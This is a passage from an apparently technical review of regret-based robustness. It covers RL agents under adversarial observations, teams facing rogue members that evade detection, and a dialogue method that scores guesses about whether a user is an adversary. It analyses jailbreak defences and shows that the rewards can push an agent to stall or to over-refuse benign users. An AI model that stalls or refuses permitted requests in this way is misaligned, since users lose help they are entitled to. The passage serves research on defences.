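$$\delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z) = R(z,\pi(z)) - \min_{s \in N(z)} R(s,\pi(z)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z'}\!\left[\delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z')\right].$$

The first term is the immediate reward if the observation is true. The second is the lowest immediate reward the same action could earn in any state near the observed one. CCER adds up the difference between the two terms over time, whether or not anyone is interfering. The formula does not include an adversary policy. The paper also proves that CCER has optimal substructure.

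The drawback of CCER is that it looks only at immediate rewards, and its next state $z'$ follows from what the agent saw. It can therefore miss a mistake that doesn't lower the immediate reward but puts the car on course for a crash that the observed situation would not have led to.

The simplest of the three algorithms, RAD-DRN, adapts deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns the value of each action from experience. Here the network learns each action's CCER instead:

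1. The agent observes $z$ and usually takes the action $a$ with the lowest predicted CCER. Occasionally it tries a random one.
2. It calculates the immediate gap $r = R(z,a) - \min_{s \in N(z)} R(s,a)$. In the experiments, it samples ten nearby states to find the minimum.
3. It stores the observation, the action, the gap and the next observation $z'$ in memory.
4. It draws past steps from memory and adjusts the network so that its prediction for each comes closer to $r + \gamma \min_{a'} \delta_{\text{CCER}}(z',a')$.

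RAD-PPO minimises CCER with a policy-gradient method. Unlike the other two methods, RAD-CHT trains against simulated adversaries. It starts with a random adversary and a random agent, then repeatedly trains each to respond to a mixture of the other's earlier, less sophisticated versions.

### When low regret means low reward

Suppose action A yields a reward of 10 if the observation is true and 5 at worst, while action B always yields 4. The CCER of A is 5 and that of B is 0, so an agent that minimises CCER chooses B. A maximin agent compares the worst rewards, 5 and 4, and chooses A, which is the better action because it yields more than B in every case.

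Something like this seems to have happened in one of the paper's driving tasks, a two-lane intersection. RAD-CHT scored 4.52 there without an attack and 4.50 against an adversary trained to minimise its score. It was almost perfectly robust, at less than half the score of WocaR, a defence that takes worst-case value into account, which got 10.0 and 9.47. (Under a different attack, WocaR fell to 3.26 and RAD-CHT stayed at 4.67.)

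The remedy, which the paper applies to RAD-DRN, is to weigh value against regret:

$$\text{Util}(z,\pi) = V^{\pi}(z) - \beta\, \delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how cautious the agent is. In the example, A is worth $10 - 5\beta$ and B is worth 4, so the agent chooses A whenever $\beta$ is below 1.2. Over a single step, the formula equals $(1-\beta)$ times the payoff as observed plus $\beta$ times the worst payoff. Between 0 and 1, $\beta$ therefore works like the agent's degree of belief that the worst case is true, except that the designers fix it in advance and the agent's observations can't change it.

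The remedy is limited because the final policy can choose only between the action with the highest value and the action with the lowest CCER. For the ambiguous request, those are full help and refusal. Bounded help comes second on both measures, so the agent could never choose it, even for values of $\beta$ at which bounded help has the highest utility.

### The 2024 results

Belaire and colleagues tested their methods on a motorway driving task against an attacker that chooses when to attack. The table gives the share of attempted attacks that changed the agent's action, and the score under attack. They report that every method scores about 22 without an attack, but their fuller results, which the table uses, range from 21.0 to 28.6. The last column comes from a separate test against an adversary trained to minimise each agent's score.

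| Method | Attacks that changed the action | Score under timed attack | Score without attack | Score against trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 5% | 4.16 | 28.55 | 2.42 |
| WocaR | 12% | 6.63 | 21.49 | 6.15 |
| RAD-DRN | 40% | 9.9 | 24.85 | 22.65 |
| RAD-PPO | 10% | 18 | 21.01 | 20.59 |
| RAD-CHT | 60% | 20.1 | 21.83 | 21.1 |

RADIAL trains the agent to keep its action the same across similar observations. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the method more exactly as minimising an upper bound on the training loss over every observation the adversary could substitute. The RADIAL agent was the hardest to fool but had the lowest score, while RAD-CHT was fooled most often and lost least. Belaire and colleagues suggest that low-regret driving could mean leaving other vehicles enough room that one error in judging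 distance does little harm.

The two columns on the timed attack deserve some caution. They come from what the paper calls an example set, with six to eight attempted attacks per method. If the figures were averages per episode, RADIAL would have had 5% of six attempts succeed, so at least 70% of its episodes would have had no changed action, and those episodes alone would have kept its average above 15. The figures must have been calculated in some other way, which the paper doesn't explain. The last column is better evidence, and the three RAD methods do far better than the others there too.

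A second comparison looks at adversarial retraining, in which the agent practises against an adversary. The tasks use two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. The PA-ATLA-PPO agent had trained against a strong learned attacker, but the test only added random noise to its observations.

| Task | Method | Score without noise | Score with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
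| Hopper | PA-ATLA-PPO | 3449 | 1564 |
| Hopper | WocaR-PPO | 3136 | 3242 |
| Hopper | RAD-PPO | 3473 | 3415 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA-PPO | 6289 | 3414 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-PPO | 3993 | 4128 |
| HalfCheetah | RAD-PPO | 4426 | 4387 |

The retrained agent lost about half its score to a disturbance much weaker than the one it had trained against, which supports the paper's claim that retraining prepares an agent only for the adversary it was trained on. WocaR, which also trains without an adversary, lost nothing either, so this result does not show that regret works better than other defences of that kind. The two methods did differ under deliberate attacks. Under one that tries to change the agent's action as much as possible, RAD-PPO scored 2783 on Hopper and WocaR 1510, though they were level on a third robot, Walker2d.

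RAD-DRN did poorly on the video game Pong, scoring 14.0 under both attacks while WocaR scored 18.7 and 20.0. Belaire and colleagues attribute this to rewards that are rare or mostly alike, which leave few differences for CCER to measure. The same problem could arise in any task where success or failure shows only at the end, including many conversations.

### From the worst case to a belief about the truth

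CCER assumes that the true state is always the worst one nearby. A follow-up paper, *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024), replaces this assumption with a belief $b$ over the nearby states. The immediate gap becomes $R(z,a) - R(b,a)$, where $R(b,a)$ is the average reward under that belief.

The belief rests on the assumption that, if the true state were $s$, an adversary would want to show whichever observation changed the agent's behaviour most. A3B, the better of the two versions, compares how much the actual observation changes the agent's behaviour with how much the strongest attack available from $s$ would change it. If that attack would have changed it far more, $s$ is probably not the true state. Morris's decision maker similarly discounts an adviser's statement by asking whether a biased adviser would have made it.

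The new quantity is guaranteed to differ from the true loss of value by at most $\gamma K \Xi/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the highest value any state can have and $\Xi$ bounds how far the adversary can shift the probabilities of what the agent sees next. This guarantee is often weak. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is $9K\Xi$, and since the loss can't exceed $K$, the bound is useful only when $\Xi$ is below 1/9.

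A3B did better than RAD in nearly every comparison. On the motorway it scored 23.2 and 22.6 under two attacks, where RAD scored 20.6 and 20.0. On HalfCheetah it scored 4986 and 5110, compared with 4240 and 4022 for RAD. Another method, Protected, did better than A3B on three of four robots against a learned long-term attacker, but it adapts over 800 complete runs with the attacker present. Belaire and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot learn from its crashes in this way.

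Using the belief does not remove the preference for consistently poor actions. If the agent gives the worst case a probability of one half, action A still has a gap of 2.5 and B has none, so the method keeps a weight that balances this gap against value. The formulas also assume an attack. Both versions score a candidate state by how differently the agent would act there, and that difference is zero for the observed state, so no state gets less weight than the one the agent sees. The belief covers which state a false observation might be hiding, but not how likely the observation is to be true.

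*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) also combines a belief with caution, but builds the belief from the history of observations. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) belongs to a line of work that calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the agent's return for any falsification up to a given size. Such guarantees need a numerical measure of that size, and there is no obvious one for language, since adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

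*World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains a motion planner for driving, defines regret in yet another way, as a fixed reference planner's score minus the trained planner's score under the same attack. The reference score doesn't depend on the planner being trained, so minimising this regret is the same as maximising that planner's score under attack. A planner trained this way would choose A over B.

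The most recent broad comparison provides some evidence in favour of adversarial retraining. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 kinds of disturbance. On average, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. In tests of one kind of disturbance at a time, ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against a learned adversary, performed best on altered observations. It is related to the method that did so badly on Hopper, so training against an adversary need not generalise poorly. The comparison leaves out RAD, A3B, RADIAL and WocaR, and the favourable results for regret-based defence come from the researchers who developed it.

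### Adversaries with unknown aims

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) considers a team trained to work together. Once in use, one member may stop cooperating because of a fault or because somebody has taken control of it. The others don't know whether this has happened, which member is affected, or what its goal is. Most earlier defences assume the goal is to do as much damage as possible, and a team prepared only for that may respond badly to a rogue member with a different goal.

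The paper models this as a Bayesian game, in which each player has a private type and the others hold beliefs about it. A type is a number from 0 to 1 that stands for a goal. A player of type 0 wants the team to succeed, and a player of type 1 wants it to fail as badly as possible. The numbers in between label all other goals, in no particular order. A player's type stays fixed for the whole episode.

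Kazari and Dán look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which has two requirements. After any history, every player's policy must be the best one given its beliefs and the other players' policies. And the beliefs must follow from the equilibrium policies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Such an equilibrium minimises the team's Bayesian regret,

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,\theta)}\!\left[\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi',\rho} - V^{\pi,\rho}\right],$$

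where $v$ is the rogue member, $\theta$ its type and $\rho$ its policy. This is regret in the ordinary sense, because it compares the team's result with the best result possible against the same adversary. A policy that did equally badly against everyone would have high regret here.

### Sorting adversaries by the damage they do

Nobody can compute a response to a continuum of goals, so Kazari and Dán divide the adversaries into a few groups. The goals are private, but their effects are not. The researchers first train a reference team in which everyone cooperates, and then measure how much an adversary would lower that team's score. With $V_{\max}$ for the score when everyone cooperates and $V_{\min}$ for the lowest score the adversary could force, its severity is

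$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V^{\pi_0,\rho}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}},$$

where $V^{\pi_0,\rho}$ is the reference team's score with the adversary present. If the team scores 100 when everyone cooperates, 20 at worst and 70 with a certain saboteur, the saboteur's severity is 30/80, or 0.375. With four equal bands, that puts it in the second. A saboteur and a member with a broken sensor land in the same band if they do the same amount of damage.

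The training method, BATPAL, then prepares the team for the worst adversary in each band. Each adversary plays in two versions of the environment, one with the reference team and one with the team being trained. It does as much harm as it can to the team being trained, but the damage it does to the reference team must stay within its band. A separate network estimates from the history of play which agents have turned against the team and how severely, and the team's policy takes this belief as an input.

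The paper proves that if the players can observe the full state, a policy designed for band $k$ of $K$ has regret of at most $k(V_{\max} - V_{\min})/K$ against any adversary in that band. In the example, this bound is 40 points against the saboteur, compared with 80 for a team that prepares for all adversaries as a single group. The bound does not improve for the most severe band. The proof also assumes that the team is already using the right policy for the band, so the bound excludes any losses while the team works out which adversary it faces.

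### How well the team copes

Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL in four environments, with four severity bands. The table shows win rates for one environment, a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II with five units on the team. The last column shows win rates for a team that knows which adversary it faces and has trained against it.

| Adversary | BATPAL | Best rival defence | No defence | Adversary known |
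|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Mildest band | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Unseen, maximum damage | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Unseen, damage while avoiding detection | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Unseen, more emphasis on looking normal | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

Across the four environments, BATPAL had the best result in 11 of 12 tests against three adversaries that no method had met in training. This is strong evidence that preparing for varied adversaries helps with new ones. BATPAL also lost no performance when everyone cooperated. The paper's claim of "almost no-regret performance" fits the adversary that simply did maximum damage, but against those that tried to look normal, BATPAL won 19 to 31 percentage points less often than the informed team. The paper also claims that BATPAL "almost always" beats rival defences even against the attacks those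 defences trained on, but by its own figures, BATPAL did so in 7 of 12 cases.

Against the adversary that did maximum damage, the StarCraft team's win rate fell from 0.72 to 0.33 when Kazari and Dán trained the team without a belief about the adversary's type. More surprisingly, it was only 0.34 when they trained the team with the true type as input instead of an estimate. They explain that the type describes an attack's severity but not its form, so a policy that relies on exact labels performs badly against unfamiliar attacks. If that carries over to dialogue, a single confident label such as "adversary" could be less useful to an agent than a graded estimate.

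The method has clear limits. With three bands instead of four, its win rate against the same adversary was 0.16. In a larger battle with ten units, the team won 32% of the time when this kind of adversary controlled two members and never when it controlled three. The belief network also learned from episodes labelled with the adversary's true type, which a simulation can supply. A dialogue agent rarely finds out afterwards what its partner wanted, so its designers would have to get labels from staged conversations or from somebody's judgement of real ones.

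## Dialogue critic-guided sampling: how it scores guesses about intent

A dialogue agent needs conversations in which the partner's true aim is recorded to learn from its mistakes about intent. In *Robust Critics*, Belaire and colleagues produce these conversations with a simulator. One language model plays the partner and pursues a goal labeled benign or adversarial, while the agent sees only the conversation. Their method, dialogue critic-guided sampling (DCGS), uses these conversations to train a critic that scores the agent's guesses about what the partner wants. Training doesn't change the language model that writes the guesses and the replies.

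The method has two forms. The value-based form, VDCGS, scores a guess by the reward it is likely to lead to. The regret-based form, RDCGS, adds a regret term adapted from the work on control tasks.

### From guesses to a reply

Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, because a patient may have taken too much. At each turn, the agent goes through five steps:

1. The frozen model reads the conversation $s$ and writes $K$ guesses about the partner's intent in ordinary language. The default is $K = 5$, which the researchers picked from a handful of values between 2 and 10 as a compromise between performance and computing cost.
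2. The critic gives each guess $z^{(k)}$ a score $Q(s, z^{(k)})$, its prediction of the total future reward if the agent acts on that guess.
3. The agent draws one guess at random, using the softmax probabilities
$$p_k = \frac{\exp Q(s, z^{(k)})}{\sum_j \exp Q(s, z^{(j)})}.$$
A guess that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to come up.
4. The frozen model writes $K$ possible replies, this time with the drawn guess added to the conversation.
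5. A second critic scores the replies, and the agent draws one of them by softmax.

One guess about the nurse might be that a patient has taken too much, so the agent should list the warning signs and say where to get urgent help. Another might be that the user plans to hurt somebody, so the agent should decline. A third might be that the user is a novelist who wants a vivid scene. In the prompts that Belaire and colleagues print, every guess pairs an "insight" about the user with an "instruction" for the next step.

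The critic's score for a guess predicts how well things will go if the agent acts on it. This differs from a belief in the Bayesian sense, which measures how likely the guess is to be true. The two tend to agree because a correct guess usually leads to a better reply. But if the agent takes the nurse for a student revising for an exam and gives the same careful answer, the false guess deserves the same score as the true one. The scores therefore can't be used to work out how probable the agent thinks each guess is.

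Because the agent draws at random, it can also pick a wrong guess that scores lower than the right one. If there are two guesses and the right one scores 1 higher, the agent draws it with probability 0.73. If an adversary keeps trying for five turns and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one wrong draw is $1 - 0.73^5$, or about 0.79. Dividing the scores by a positive number below 1 before applying the softmax would make the agent more likely to draw the higher-scoring guess. The paper's theory includes this divisor, called the temperature, but the method leaves it at 1.

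Kim and colleagues (2022) used a critic to steer a frozen model before DCGS did, in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*. Their critic guides the choice of each token, which requires access to the model's next-token probabilities. DCGS chooses among finished texts instead, so its critic can run on a small open model and select from the output of a larger one that the public can reach only through a paid interface.

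### What the agent gets rewarded for

The reward for a turn is the sum of two parts, each 0 or 1:

$$r = R_{\text{helpful}} + R_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The helpfulness reward is 1 if the partner is benign and another language model judges that the reply does what they asked. It is always 0 when the partner is an adversary. The harmlessness reward applies to every partner and is 1 if a guardrail model, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text, classifies the reply as safe.

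For the nurse, the list of warning signs earns 2 and a refusal earns 1. The novelist's scene doesn't answer the nurse's question, so it earns 0 if the guardrail also flags it. If the critic predicted these rewards exactly and counted only this turn, the agent would draw the three guesses with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Belaire and colleagues argue that the two rewards pull in opposite directions, so that neither constant refusal nor constant compliance can earn the maximum. That is true across a mixture of conversations. It is less clear that the rewards teach an agent to treat two people differently when they send the same words. Unless the guardrail has some way to tell the two apart, it will give the same verdict on the same reply, which leaves these possibilities:

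| Reply | Benign partner | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that the guardrail passes | 2 | 1 |
| Answer that the guardrail flags | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |

Within a single turn, the agent can pick the best reply from the guardrail's result alone, whatever the partner's intent. Answering is at least as good as refusing if the guardrail passes the answer, and refusing is at least as good as answering if the guardrail flags it.

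Intent affects the rest of the conversation, because an adversary who gets an answer may follow up with a bolder request. Unlike a reward for single turns, a critic that predicts future rewards can account for this.

Looking ahead can also give the agent an incentive to stall. A simulated conversation continues until the agent completes a benign task, which earns 2, or produces something harmful. A harmless but useless reply earns 1 and lets the conversation continue. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, three such replies are worth $1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97$, more than the 2 for completing the task immediately. How strong this incentive is in practice depends on how soon conversations end and how readily the judge counts an interim answer as helpful.

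### How the critic learns

The critic runs the conversation and a guess about intent through the frozen language model and takes the output of its last hidden layer, a long list of numbers that represents the text. A small trainable part, the head, turns those numbers into a score. Because only the head is trained, 500 simulated conversations and about six hours on two Nvidia H100 processors were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters.

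The head learns by temporal-difference learning, in which a prediction moves towards a slightly better-informed one made a step later. Suppose the agent acts on guess $z$, earns reward $r$ and arrives at the longer conversation $s'$. The target for the prediction is

$$Q^{\text{TD}}(s,z) = r(s,z) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',z')\big],$$

where $z'$ is a guess that the frozen model makes at the next turn. In practice, the method averages over the $K$ guesses it has sampled there. If the turn earned 1 and the next turn's guesses score 3 on average, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 3 = 3.97$. A critic that had predicted 3.2 would then adjust its head to reduce the squared difference, $0.77^2$.

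The average weights the next guesses equally, although the running system would favour those with higher scores. The critic therefore predicts what would happen if the agent chose carefully now and then went back to the frozen model's own guesses. This is a deliberate part of the theory, because the improvement argument compares DCGS with the frozen model.

Scoring can only select from the guesses the frozen model proposes, and all five may be of the same kind. If the model proposes a suspicious reading 1% of the time, five independent guesses will include none in 95% of cases. During training, Belaire and colleagues therefore add two fixed guesses, one that the partner is benign and one that the partner is malicious. This exposes the critic to both kinds of guess at every turn, and to the results of trusting an adversary and of suspecting an honest user.

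According to the paper, the system prompt supplies these two guesses. The appendix prints one prompt headed "benign assumption" and another headed "adversarial assumption", but neither tells the model to assume anything about the user, and the first asks for a mixture of benign and problematic readings. The exact wording of the fixed guesses is therefore unclear.

### Giving credit to individual words

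The second critic scores replies. Its reward includes a bonus for agreeing with the guess that the agent has drawn:

$$\mathcal{I}(s,z,a) = r(s,z,a) + \operatorname{Sim}(z,a).$$

$\operatorname{Sim}$ is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the guess and the reply, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The bonus keeps the reply close to the plan. It is just as large when the guess is wrong, so an error in the first stage carries over into the second. At most, the bonus counts as much as being harmless.

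A reward for a whole reply doesn't show which words earned it. The method finds out by deleting tokens from the finished reply and checking how far the reward drops. To keep the number of combinations manageable, it considers only the tokens to which the language model's last layer pays most attention, and it deletes no more than two at a time. The credit for token $\tau_i$ is the average drop over all the deletions that include it:

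$$\rho(\tau_i) = \text{average of } \big[\mathcal{I}(s,z,a) - \mathcal{I}(s,z,a')\big],$$

where $a'$ runs through the shortened replies.

Belaire and colleagues use the sentence "Do not transfer to accounts that are not verified" to explain why pairs are needed. Deleting the first "not" turns good advice into bad, but deleting both makes it harmless again. Suppose the full sentence scores 1.5, the version without the first "not" scores 0.5, and the version without either scores 1.4. If these are the only deletions, the credit for the first "not" is the average of the two drops in score, 1.0 and 0.1, which is 0.55.

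The critic then learns to predict each token's credit plus the discounted credit of the tokens likely to follow:

$$Q(\tau_i) = \rho(\tau_i) + \gamma \sum_{\tau_{i+1}} P(\tau_{i+1})\, Q(\tau_{i+1}).$$

To choose a reply, the agent averages these predictions over all its tokens and applies the softmax to the $K$ averages.

This average can give nearly the same credits to a good reply and a harmful one. If a reply stays safe and helpful whichever two words are deleted, its reward remains 2 and every token gets a credit near 0. The credits are also near 0 for a long reply that is harmful throughout, because deleting any two words leaves its reward at 0. The score reflects how much of the reward depends on a few words and may miss how high the reward is. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among contributors, avoids this by considering deletions of every size, so that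 the shares add up to the total. However, that calculation becomes too large for a reply of several hundred tokens.

In the researchers' own comparison, their method did better than two simpler ones, one that gives every token an equal share of the reward and one that gives later tokens more. Their method evidently captures something useful, at least in the medical conversations used in the test.

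### Why the draw improves on the frozen model

Belaire and colleagues prove that a guess drawn by DCGS has, on average, at least as high a score from the critic as a guess taken directly from the frozen model. This holds for any number of candidates $K$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_K}[Q(s,z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi^{\text{ref}}}[Q(s,z)],$$

where $\pi_K$ is the distribution of the drawn guess and $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model's own distribution. The proof takes four steps:

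1. Fix one list of guesses and call their scores $x_1, \dots, x_K$. Define the weighted average
$$A(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_i x_i e^{\lambda x_i}}{\sum_i e^{\lambda x_i}}.$$
2. At $\lambda = 0$ all the weights are equal, so $A(0)$ is the plain average of the scores. At $\lambda = 1$ the weights are the softmax probabilities, so $A(1)$ is the average score of the guess that DCGS draws.
3. The derivative of $A(\lambda)$ is the variance of the scores under the current weights. A variance is never negative, so $A$ never falls as $\lambda$ rises, and $A(1) \ge A(0)$. If the scores are not all equal, the inequality is strict.
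4. Now average over all the lists that the frozen model could have written. If each guess comes independently from the frozen model, the plain average $A(0)$ becomes the expected score of a single guess from that model, which gives the result.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the plain average is 1 and the softmax average is about 1.58.

A second result describes what happens as $K$ grows. The distribution of the drawn guess approaches

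$$\pi^+(z \mid s) \propto \pi^{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\, \exp Q(s,z),$$

which statisticians call an exponential tilting of the frozen model's distribution. Cicero's planner uses the same formula with an imitation model in place of $\pi^{\text{ref}}$. The two systems put very different things in the exponent, however. Cicero raises the probability of a move that benefits the partner, because the partner has a reason to make it. DCGS raises the probability of a guess that benefits the agent.

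### Where the guarantee stops

The proof holds for any scores, whether or not they come from a trained critic. Suppose the true rewards of three guesses are 2, 1 and 0, but a bad critic scores them 0, 1 and 2. DCGS still raises the average score from 1 to 1.58, but the average reward falls from 1 to 0.42.

The paper's abstract promises an improvement in expected return, which is the reward that the agent actually accumulates. The theorem covers only the critic's score. A classical result in reinforcement learning closes the gap if the critic is exactly right: an agent that does at least as well as the frozen model at every turn, by the frozen model's true values, also does at least as well over the whole conversation. A trained critic is never exactly right. If none of its scores is off by more than $\epsilon$, then

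$$\text{gain in true value} \;\ge\; \text{gain in the critic's score} - 2\epsilon$$

at any one turn. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gain in score is 0.58, so errors of up to about 0.28 could not undo it. Larger errors could, and an adaptive adversary has every reason to look for conversations in which the critic overrates a trusting guess. More candidates give no protection against this, because they also give the agent more chances to come across an overrated guess.

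The earlier critic in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) partly guards against uncertainty by scoring the same action several times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and keeping the lowest score. The scores tend to spread out where the network is unsure, so this lowers the scores of actions with uncertain results more than those with predictable results. That critic can also take the user's goal as an input, because it only evaluates an agent and doesn't have to run alongside it. The DCGS critic has to work without the goal, and its published formulas don't adjust for its uncertainty.

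The theorem also assumes that the guesses are independent draws from the frozen model. In the printed prompts, the model writes them one at a time, sees the earlier ones and is told to make the next one different. The first three steps of the proof still hold, since they apply to any list, but the fourth does not. The proof then shows only that DCGS does better, by the critic's scores, than picking a guess at random from the same list. Adding fixed guesses also invalidates the fourth step.

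Belaire and colleagues also claim that group-relative objectives lack the improvement property. These objectives, which many developers use to train language models, score each candidate against the others in its group. The claim is wrong for the resampling step alone, because subtracting the group's average from every score does not change the softmax probabilities, so the inequality still holds. The better argument for their critic is that it predicts rewards from later turns, which a comparison of this turn's rewards cannot do.

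### The robust objective as printed

In RDCGS, the agent's score for a guess combines the critic $Q$ with a second one, $\delta$, which learns from a regret signal:

$$\delta(s,z) = r(s,z) - r_{\min}(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s',z')\big], \qquad r_{\min}(s) = \min_k r(s, z^{(k)}),$$

$$\text{score}(z) = \beta\, Q(s,z) - (1-\beta)\, \delta(s,z).$$

The baseline $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward among the $K$ guesses at the current turn. The constant $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 makes the method identical to VDCGS. Belaire and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and report that 0.2 worked best. They say they want to choose guesses that do well with a benign partner and still "maintain performance when the partner's true behavior is adversarial".

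The problem comes from the baseline. In their 2024 method for control tasks, Belaire and colleagues held the agent's action fixed and took the minimum over the states that might be true, so a small gap between reward and baseline was good. The new formula holds the conversation fixed and takes the minimum over the agent's own guesses. The gap now measures how much better a guess is than the worst one on the list, so a large gap is good, but the score still subtracts it.

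For a single turn, $Q$ is just $r$ and $\delta$ is $r - r_{\min}$, which gives

$$\beta r - (1-\beta)(r - r_{\min}) = (2\beta - 1)\, r + (1-\beta)\, r_{\min}.$$

The last term is the same for every guess, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change a softmax. Only $(2\beta - 1)\,r$ matters. When $\beta$ is below 1/2, this factor is negative, and a higher reward makes a guess less likely. The table applies the formula to the nurse's three guesses:

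| $\beta$ | Factor on reward | Guess with reward 2 | Guess with reward 1 | Guess with reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

At the default of 0.2, the agent would choose the worst guess more than half the time and do worse than if it had picked one at random. The improvement theorem doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees that the combined score rises, and here the combined score rises when the reward falls.

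The two fixed guesses from training, benign and malicious, show how the method scores guesses about intent. With a benign partner who has a harmless request, the benign guess leads to a useful answer worth 2 and the malicious guess to a refusal worth 1. With an adversary who has a harmful request, the benign guess leads to a harmful answer worth 0 and the malicious guess to a refusal worth 1. In both cases, the "regret" signal is 1 for the correct guess and 0 for the wrong one. Even with perfect critics, an agent choosing between these two guesses would pick the correct one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 35% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$.

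### Looking further ahead

Conversations last more than one turn, so later rewards might conceivably repair the formula. Let $M(s,z)$ be the discounted total of the baselines, this turn's and all later ones. If both critics are accurate and assume the same future guesses, then $\delta = Q - M$, and the score becomes

$$(2\beta - 1)\, Q(s,z) + (1-\beta)\, M(s,z).$$

With $\beta = 0.2$ this is $-0.6\,Q + 0.8\,M$. The second term does favour something that sounds robust, namely conversations in which even the agent's worst guess will do well. But the first term still penalises reward, including future reward. Suppose three guesses each earn 1 now and lead to different final turns. Leaving out discounting and the baseline that they share at the current turn, they score as follows:

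| Rewards of the guesses available at the final turn | Average | Lowest | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.49 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.18 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.33 |

The formula correctly ranks the first guess highest. But it also ranks a future in which the agent is certain to fail above one in which it might succeed, which is inconsistent with any sensible notion of robustness. This happens because failing in every case keeps $Q$ low.

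### What the baseline may have been meant to do

The obvious correction, changing the minus sign to a plus, would make the agent prefer good guesses again but would not make it robust. For one turn the score would be $r - (1-\beta)\,r_{\min}$, and because the baseline drops out of the softmax, $\beta$ would not affect the choice. Over several turns the score would be $Q - (1-\beta)M$, which penalizes a guess when even the worst later guess would do well.

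Another candidate applies the 2024 definition to dialogue by keeping the reply fixed and varying the partner's intent. Under the paper's rewards, an answer that passes the guardrail is worth 2 with a benign partner and 1 with an adversary, a gap of 1. A refusal is worth 1 with either, so it has no gap. If the agent believes with probability 0.9 that the partner is benign, the answer has an expected reward of 1.9. At $\beta = 0.2$, the answer scores $0.2 \times 1.9 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.42$ and the refusal scores 0.2. The agent would mostly refuse, although the answer is at least as good with either partner. The regret methods showed the same preference for consistently poor actions in driving.

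A baseline built on the agent's belief, as in the follow-up on control tasks by Belaire and colleagues, does better. The gap for the answer would then be the reward if the partner is benign minus the expected reward, $2 - 1.9 = 0.1$. The answer would score $0.38 - 0.08 = 0.30$ and beat the refusal. At this value of $\beta$, it would still beat the refusal as long as the agent put the probability of a benign partner above 0.8. This version needs an explicit probability for each intent, which DCGS doesn't calculate.

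So the printed formula itself is at fault. Belaire and colleagues describe the gap as how much a guess "improves over the worst plausible intent", which is what the equation calculates, but then they minimise it. The equations come from the first version of the paper, from July 2026, and may not match what was run in the experiments. In the same version, they also say that an agent that always refuses would lose the harmlessness reward with benign partners, when they must mean the helpfulness reward, and they describe the critic's head as a linear formula in the main text but as a two-layer network in the appendix.

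The reported results also suggest a mismatch. If the experiments had used the printed formula with accurate critics, values of $\beta$ near 0.9 should have performed best, and RDCGS should have performed worse than VDCGS. Instead, the paper reports the best performance at 0.2, and RDCGS stopped more attacks than VDCGS in nearly every comparison.

The printed formula could have produced some of this. Only a trusting guess can earn a reward of 2, so a critic that can't tell partners apart may give trusting guesses higher scores. Reversing the preference would then make the agent more suspicious of everyone, which stops attacks but leaves some benign users without an answer. This would explain why RDCGS completed fewer benign tasks than VDCGS with the paper's main model, but not why completion mostly held steady or rose with other models. The code would show whether the experiments subtracted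 the gap and which minimum they took.

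## Dialogue critic-guided sampling: what the tests show

Whichever version of the regret formula Belaire and colleagues ran, their results come from conversations with a simulated partner. Most safety datasets consist of single prompts, so the researchers built a simulator that turns each prompt into a goal for a whole conversation. They used four datasets:

- CARES-18k contains questions to a clinical assistant. Some are harmless, some only sound dangerous, and some are adversarial.
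- WildJailbreak contains requests to a general assistant, including harmless ones, openly harmful ones and harmful ones in disguise.
- RedBench gathers prompts from other collections. The researchers used two of its sources for harmless requests that sound toxic and a third for adversarial prompts.
- HarmBench contains openly harmful requests only, so it can't reveal over-refusal.

### A partner who works up to the question

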